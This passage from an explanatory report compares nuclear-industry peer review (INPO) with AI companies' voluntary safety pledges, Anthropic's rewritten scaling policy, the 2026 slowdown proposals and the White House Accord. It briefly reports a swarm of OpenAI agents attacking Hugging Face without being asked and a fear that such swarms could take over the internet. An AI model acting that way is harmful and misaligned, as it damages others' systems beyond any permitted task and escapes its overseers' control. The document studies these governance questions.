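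INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A plant with a 5 must shut down, but no site has received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announces only the plants that earned a 1, and the public never sees the grades.

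The grades also affect a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which may look at the ratings and charges less for well-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would risk losing its cover. None had tried by 2011. The threat of losing cover is believable because the other utilities would have to help pay for damage at a badly run plant.

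INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors but couldn't get a satisfactory response. Its concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company asked to restart the plant, a panel assembled by INPO condemned its recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

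### Whether INPO made reactors safer

The commission reports that over three decades American reactors became more efficient and needed far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It concludes that INPO appears to have helped.

That is a before-and-after comparison, which is much weaker evidence than the studies of Responsible Care. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Other things also changed after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes the improvement in safety culture to new regulations and tougher enforcement, backed by protesters who had learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. Operators also gained years of experience with the same reactors, and because unplanned shutdowns cost money, they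 had a reason to prevent them even without inspections.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, which is hard for outsiders to judge because the grades are secret. But secrecy may make staff more willing to admit mistakes to inspectors, and INPO shares the lessons with other plants without naming the site.

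INPO's method gives its supporters a better argument than the accident figures do. Its inspectors can find problems that a regulator might miss, because they run similar plants themselves and INPO pays salaries that match the industry's. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has little reason to rate a private inspector above the NRC, yet Camacho, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes Nieh as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

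### Self-regulation with a state behind it

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms (1996) | All 26 utilities with reactors (about 2010) |
| Shared reputation | An accident could lower other firms' share prices | An accident could threaten every reactor in the country |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems from 2005 | Teams with staff from other utilities visit every two years |
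| Penalty | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Poor grades before other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the regulator |
| Outside regulator | Government enforced pollution and workplace law, not the code | The NRC could shut a plant that INPO had reported |

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages and fishing communities that had managed shared water, forests and fish for generations without ruining them. In her 1990 work, she identified features that the lasting arrangements shared. It was clear who belonged, and the people bound by the rules could help change them. Monitors were members themselves or answered to the members. Penalties were graduated, starting small and growing with more serious or repeated offences. Governments accepted the community's right to make its own rules. In Barnett and King's shorter version, members must be able to negotiate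 common rules, observe whether others follow them and enforce them.

Both industries let their members write the rules. Responsible Care also had a clear list of members, but most of the firms that shared the industry's reputation weren't on it. It had no monitoring by other members until 1996, when it added a voluntary peer review that covered only management systems. Its penalties weren't graduated. The association could encourage a slow member, offer it help or embarrass it at a meeting, but the only stronger penalty was expulsion. Members could reasonably doubt that the association would expel a firm, because it would lose the firm's dues and its influence over the firm, while the firm's next accident would still damage the whole industry.

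INPO comes much closer to Ostrom's description. The utilities monitor one another, and a plant that performs badly faces a low grade first, then extra inspections and higher premiums, and finally the regulator. The early steps put little burden on the other members, so they have no reason to avoid taking them.

But Ostrom's communities often enforced their rules themselves, while INPO depends on the government for its strongest penalty. INPO's supporters tend to play this down. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and the private peer reviews rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant and knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

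Peach Bottom is hard to reconcile with that view. Its managers resisted peer pressure from INPO until the NRC closed the plant. King and Lenox cite Rees's later description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and add that government regulation had reduced competition between the utilities. A utility with a local monopoly doesn't lose customers to a less careful rival when it spends money on safety. It also needs a federal licence to run a reactor, which gives the regulator a power that no agency has had over AI companies that make voluntary safety commitments.

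Electric utilities have also tried self-regulation without a strong regulator. Many burn coal, which leaves toxic ash. After political opposition blocked government rules for the ash, the utilities relied on their own voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. One failure can't prove that the voluntary plan was to blame, and people fear coal ash much less than a meltdown. Still, the failure suggests that INPO's success owes more to the conditions around nuclear power than to any special talent utilities have for policing themselves.

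The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit either, because it was already regulating reactors when Three Mile Island melted down, and it doesn't inspect management as closely as INPO does. INPO is therefore good, though not conclusive, evidence that an industry body can make a regulator more effective. It offers little support for replacing the regulator with such a body, because INPO has never worked without a regulator.

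INPO may also be unable to keep its complete membership. Camacho reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining. Even as nonmembers, they would benefit from the reputation that the older operators have built, and an accident at one of their reactors could threaten the other operators. Because membership is voluntary, the established utilities can't order the startups to join. The utilities would have to rely on insurers to require membership, or on the NRC to make operating harder for companies that stay out.

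## Anthropic's pause pledge and the clauses about rivals

American utilities inspect one another's reactors, backed by a federal regulator. AI companies had no comparable regulator when they began to promise restraint, so each wrote its own rules and judged for itself whether it had kept them. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield believed that many AI companies would like to be more careful than competition allows, which makes care a collective action problem. They listed five conditions that help companies cooperate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its pledge with few of them in place.

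### The pledge of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards matched to the dangers of models at that level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The pledge remained in the policy through version 2.2, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

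Anthropic did change the details. In October 2024 it reported on its compliance during the first year. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

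In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic was deciding whether a requirement it had to meet itself was too strict.

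### What replaced it

Anthropic's rewritten policy came out on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI systems that can greatly speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by a leading state nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. These are mostly activities rather than the result it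 recommends. The audits of Responsible Care had the same weakness.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) as the outside participants in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it did so in October, almost three months early. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't reach it.

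Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The company may argue that its models add little danger because rivals' models would create much of it anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report.

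Anthropic's only firm promise to delay is now in an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
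| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise resembles what a leader would do anyway in the 2013 race model, where a developer with a large enough lead takes full precautions. In theory, it therefore adds little restraint, although a real company with a lead might still be tempted to hurry for the revenue. In the second promise, Anthropic commits to taking precautions if everyone else does, which is the cooperative choice in a stag hunt. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a rule is most needed.

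In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations. That sentence is still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic called the addition a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition gives rivals little information about what Anthropic will do.

Anthropic also changed its oversight rules in 2026. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead.

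### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

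The argument depends on how much risk Anthropic's own work adds and how much a pause would change the risk from its rivals. The policy estimates neither. Suppose Anthropic's work adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A pause would remove those 2 points, so it would make the world less safe only if the risk from rivals rose by more than 2 points, because they sped up or lost the benefit of Anthropic's safety research. If the pause persuaded rivals to slow down, the risk from them might fall instead, as it did in the race model when one team committed to full safety before the other chose.

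A second reason is that a company cannot provide all of the protection alone. The security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal from it. Under Anthropic's recommendations, companies bound by a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as potential thieves. An agreement would thus make the standard easier to meet for its members than for a company acting alone, which must also guard against its rivals.

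In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. This reason concerns values and corresponds to enmity in the race model. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

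### Critics of the change

The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust. It objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people who relied on its promises. Amodei's own account suggests that it did benefit. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, although he doesn't mention the pause pledge.

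A broken promise can also make later ones less useful. In the stag hunt from the first section, a firm should test its product only if it thinks its rival has more than a 50% chance of testing too. If the rival promises to test and the firm thinks there is an 80% chance it will keep its word, the firm tests. But if the firm sees the rival abandon another promise that has become expensive to keep, and lowers its estimate to 40%, it skips the test, even if the rival's promise to test is sincere.

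The dispute continued in the autumn. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the critic Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, alongside its $500 billion of deals for computing power. He also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had set the company back, such as holding back its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he said Anthropic had held the model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

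That delay is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic cares only about speed, but weaker evidence of what it will decide next time. A rival choosing how careful to be has to predict Anthropic's behaviour, which is easier to do from a rule than from a record of case-by-case decisions.

Defenders of the rewrite reply that the policy never needed unbreakable promises to be useful. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes an earlier hope that governments wanting strong rules would treat company practices as a minimum for regulation, and a belief that even a practice companies might later drop could influence policy. GovAI reports that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which partly supports this view. But if regulators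 take industry practice as their minimum, a company that weakens its practice may also lower that minimum for everyone.

### Whether the first pledge was unconditional

The main text of Anthropic's earlier policy matched the company's description of it, requiring safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but footnotes allowed exceptions. One in the 2023 version allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, another footnote allowed a broader exception. If a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

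The pledge had exceptions from the start, and one of them already contained the reasoning behind the rewrite. Critics who call the old promise unconditional overstate it, and Anthropic now does too. The important change is in how the policy handles uncertainty about rivals. The old rule required Anthropic to pause unless it could establish an exception. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, as the new appendix sets out, so it can go ahead when it is unsure what they are doing.

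Anthropic did not need the rewrite to avoid an immediate pause, although the timing also looks suspicious. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier research threshold, known as AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to explain how it was managing the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, and it had just published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6.

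### A threshold that is hard to measure

The new promises to delay take effect only at the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has revised twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace at which AI systems improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Under the July version, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if the pace of progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

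The second test compares the pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose AI systems used to improve by 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so the pace would be 5 points without AI's help, but AI brings it back to 10. AI has doubled the pace, yet the threshold hasn't been crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend may simply continue and never run away. That is a reasonable way to define a runaway process, but it may delay when the promises take effect.

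*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a share filing of 10 November 2026, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already reviewed the question using confidential data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

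If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, the first promise in the appendix may apply. Whether it must then delay depends on how close its rivals are, and in the filing it said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. Anthropic had decided to postpone training its next model before it declared the threshold met. Amodei announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying the company did this proactively. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't audit the new one. The blogger still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

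### Similar clauses at other companies

A year before the rewrite, three of Anthropic's competitors had made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that reducing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

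In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind made an argument similar to the one Anthropic made later. It said that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers use them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not specify what event would trigger a change or what minimum safeguards it would keep.

Meta's framework of the same month worked less directly. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A rival's careless release of an equally dangerous model could therefore relax Meta's restrictions without any special clause, because Meta's model would no longer be the only way to carry out the attack.

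### When a conditional promise deters a rival

A promise that depends on rivals provides one of the five aids from 2019, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, because the company that makes it won't be the only one bearing the cost of care. That makes it easier to sign. It can also work as a threat. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a firm that skips the test earns 5 million a year while its rival keeps testing, 1 million once both skip, and 3 million if both test. Suppose the rival will drop its test as soon as it notices the breach, after a fraction f of the year. Breaking the agreement then earns

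5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f,

which is less than 3 only if f is below one half. The threat is believable, because a firm whose rival has skipped the test earns more by skipping too. But it deters only if the rival notices within six months, and it fails in a race that an early lead decides for good.

The published clauses are weaker than this threat. OpenAI and DeepMind said they might loosen their safeguards, so a rival couldn't count on retaliation. OpenAI also ruled out loosening that would meaningfully add to the danger, which protects the public but leaves the rival with less to fear. Such a clause mainly helps a company avoid being left behind. A company that already wants to spend less on safety can use it as an excuse once it finds one careless competitor, which is easier when there are more competitors.

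Anthropic's second promise has the opposite weakness, since it takes effect only if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful. Suppose there are five competitors, and each has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others. The chance that all five are careful is 59%. If Anthropic has only an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each careful company, again independently, the chance that the promise takes effect falls to 19%. In June, Tech Trenches made a blunter version of this criticism about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did. It argued that one rival never will, so Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge.

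### How a mistake can spread

Companies see little of one another's precautions, so they will sometimes think a rival has loosened its safeguards when it hasn't. If each of five companies has a 5% chance a year of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it within three years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If that company then loosens its own safeguards in response, the others see a real reduction, and their clauses apply without any error on their part.

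How far this goes depends on how strongly each company responds. Let two companies begin with 100 points of safety, and let A wrongly drop 10. Each then drops a further share r of whatever the other has dropped. In the end A has dropped

10/(1 − r²)

points, and B has dropped r times as much. If r is 0.5, A loses about 13 points and B about 7. If r is 0.9, they lose 53 and 47. If each matches the other in full, neither stops until it has no safeguards left. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's keeps its own r below 1, which is its most useful feature here. Its duty to confirm the facts first also makes the original mistake less likely, and its duty to announce the change gives the accused company a chance to correct the record.

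### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems before release and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

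At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic's rewritten policy fits this second promise poorly, although a company that sets its own thresholds can always argue that it hasn't crossed one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

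Neither study measured what companies do in private. A firm may protect its model weights well but publish nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. A good framework doesn't prove that a firm follows it, either. But a competitor deciding whether to invoke its own clause sees much the same public record, and for most companies that record contains too little to tell a careful rival from a careless one.

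## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the White House Accord

An AI company that slows down can't easily tell whether its rivals are doing the same. In 2026 people at the leading companies began asking for a way to slow all of them together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from July, has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models. They include Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

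They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a joint slowdown would need, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that such tools may be necessary. In a stag hunt, firms take care only if they expect the others to, and a public letter can help create that expectation. But the employees who explained their signatures spoke only for themselves, and the letter doesn't commit any company to anything.

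### From September to November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress for two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

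He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own pledge to pause, committed only to the first step, giving evaluators access.

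Other chief executives welcomed the call to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but he said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That is a much weaker proposal, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

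On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns safety checks but doesn't limit the pace of development. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published more specific proposals for slowing down.

Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considered the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In his second essay, Amodei also outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a rule that would block more capable models until safety has improved enough.

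The speed limit is a waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

To see what the rule would prevent, suppose a company takes 100 days to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The next three would take 50, 25 and 12.5 days, and if the halving continued, the total would stay under 200 days however many models the company built. A 60-day wait would limit a chain of models that each help build the next to about six advances a year. The limit would be four with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. People and older models can keep working during the wait, so the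 rule limits the feedback between models rather than progress in general.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. Altman and Brockman argued that companies need shared standards so that the more careful ones don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

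They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI began to publish its own figures, although rivals could learn something from them.

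Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but companies could compare their results only if they used the same text and split it into words or word fragments the same way. Later training, or more time to work on each problem, can also make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay on the permitted side of a perplexity threshold while its model became more dangerous. Altman and Brockman do say companies should use other tests as well.

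### The Accord as a safety standard

In the one-page Accord, each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. First, the company will control how its models behave during training and use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team will check those controls. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

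This is more outside scrutiny than several of the companies had accepted before, but it leaves them a great deal of freedom. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. The auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company plans to monitor one in a hundred of its agents' sessions and does so, an honest auditor can confirm that the monitoring works as intended, even if it misses most attacks. Responsible Care's auditors similarly certified chemical companies' management systems without setting a limit on emissions.

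None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so a rival has little more reason than before to believe the company is careful. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could share audit results at those meetings. At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by comparison, every chief executive hears every plant's grade.

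The Accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". He was considering a ten-person committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't explain how it would work.

American law against deceptive business practices might give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The FTC would have to show that a company had probably misled reasonable customers about something that affected their choices. The signatories wrote that their controls would give customers confidence, which would help the FTC's case. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would run a serious risk of prosecution. A company that hired a lenient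 auditor would be much harder to prosecute, because the Accord doesn't define "robust" controls. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. The law could therefore probably punish a plain lie about the Accord, but it couldn't strengthen a weak safety programme.

The largest omission is a limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The four layers set no capability level at which a company must stop, so a company could honour all of them while developing AI as fast as it can. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, and no Chinese developer is a party.

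Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a signatory, called the Accord a starting point, and its text allows the promises to be made law later. The Montreal Protocol also grew stricter over time, but its trade ban gave countries a reason to stay, whereas a company that dislikes the Accord's next version loses only some goodwill by leaving.

### What each proposal would prevent

| Proposal | Deviation it makes harder | Deviation it leaves open |
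|---|---|---|
| One company's voluntary delay | None by its rivals | Rivals carry on, and the company can end the delay when it likes |
| Embedded evaluators | Secretly breaking a promise | Refusing evaluators, or promising too little |
| White House Accord | Operating with no controls or audit | Weak controls that pass the audit, and racing |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Advancing without matching safeguards, if every company takes part | Gaming the measure, or lobbying to move the threshold |
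| American law | Staying out, for companies under American jurisdiction | Gaming the reports, lobbying for weaker rules, and development abroad |
| Agreement between states | Racing by developers in the countries that sign | Secret training, and withdrawal |

A voluntary delay can start at once, but it influences rivals only by example. Amodei thinks examples are powerful because companies compete for staff who care about safety. Events that autumn partly support this view. OpenAI quickly matched his promise on evaluators, but that promise slows neither company much, and a delay is harder to copy. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic kept selling new products too, including two new Claude models that came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

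Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, could confirm that a delay is real. They could see, for example, when a training run starts or whether a company has mislabelled ordinary research as safety work to escape the 14-day wait. How much they find depends on what the company shows them. The blog thezvi reports that companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator that relies on the company for access also has little power if the company refuses to change. Peach Bottom's managers similarly resisted nuclear inspectors until the regulator closed the plant.

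A law could require companies to admit evaluators and punish those that ignored them, and it would also apply to companies that never made a promise. But thezvi doubts that Congress could describe a risk report precisely enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. The waiting period is easier to check, since it depends on dates and computer records. Its weak point is the exemption for safety work, because much research makes a model both easier to control and more useful.

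Only an agreement between states could bind developers in both the United States and China, but it would also be the hardest to verify. Amodei puts it last in his plan and calls for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". In the meantime, he supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would limit how fast Chinese developers can go without requiring their consent.

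### A rival with worse values

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but fear a Chinese lead more. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, an authoritarian government may be the first to control very powerful systems. It could use them to gain a military advantage or to suppress opposition permanently. These opponents argue that a country might take too many risks and still avoid disaster, but might never regain a lead it had lost.

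Amodei's own figures strengthen the objection. He hopes slowing down will give safety research an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. If China kept its present pace, a slowdown long enough to achieve his aim would use up the whole lead. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July letter but commented that such measures work only if they are international.

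This reasoning assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, an assumption the newsletter ChinaTalk questioned in December 2026. It estimated that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers follow by training models on the answers of American systems (distillation), buying training materials months later at a fraction of the original price, and learning from published or stolen techniques.

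Part of the estimate comes from IFP, a think tank, which calculated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimated that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

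A limit on computing power would shrink the lead more, but perhaps by less than it seems. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so by the same trend each doubling accounts for a little over three of the 13 months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, a 13-month lead would shrink to just under 10 months, before accounting for any copying.

The estimate supports a slowdown better than a complete stop. Chinese developers who are 13 or 14 months behind without help would still reach today's American level in a little over a year, and sooner if they could keep copying existing models. The United States would therefore probably lose its lead during a two-year halt. There is little evidence on how much distillation helps. The six-month delay in the example would protect the lead, but it applies only to releases, so it wouldn't slow the research inside American companies that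 worries Amodei.

American companies are also trying to prevent copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming work is especially hard to protect because customers have to see what the model does to their code. If the safeguards succeed, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so it would slow less if American companies slowed down.

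How much of the lead a slowdown costs can matter as much as how bad a Chinese success would be. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 10%, whoever wins, and that China has a 10% chance of winning. Slowing down cuts the risk to 5% but raises China's chance to 20%. With enmity e, as in the 2013 race model, slowing down is worthwhile if

0.95 × (1 − 0.2e) > 0.90 × (1 − 0.1e),

which means that e must be below 0.5. If slowing down raises China's chance only to 15%, the limit on e rises to about 0.95. Even someone who thought a Chinese success almost as bad as a disaster would then prefer to slow down. These probabilities are invented, and someone who expects a slowdown to do little for safety would get a different answer.

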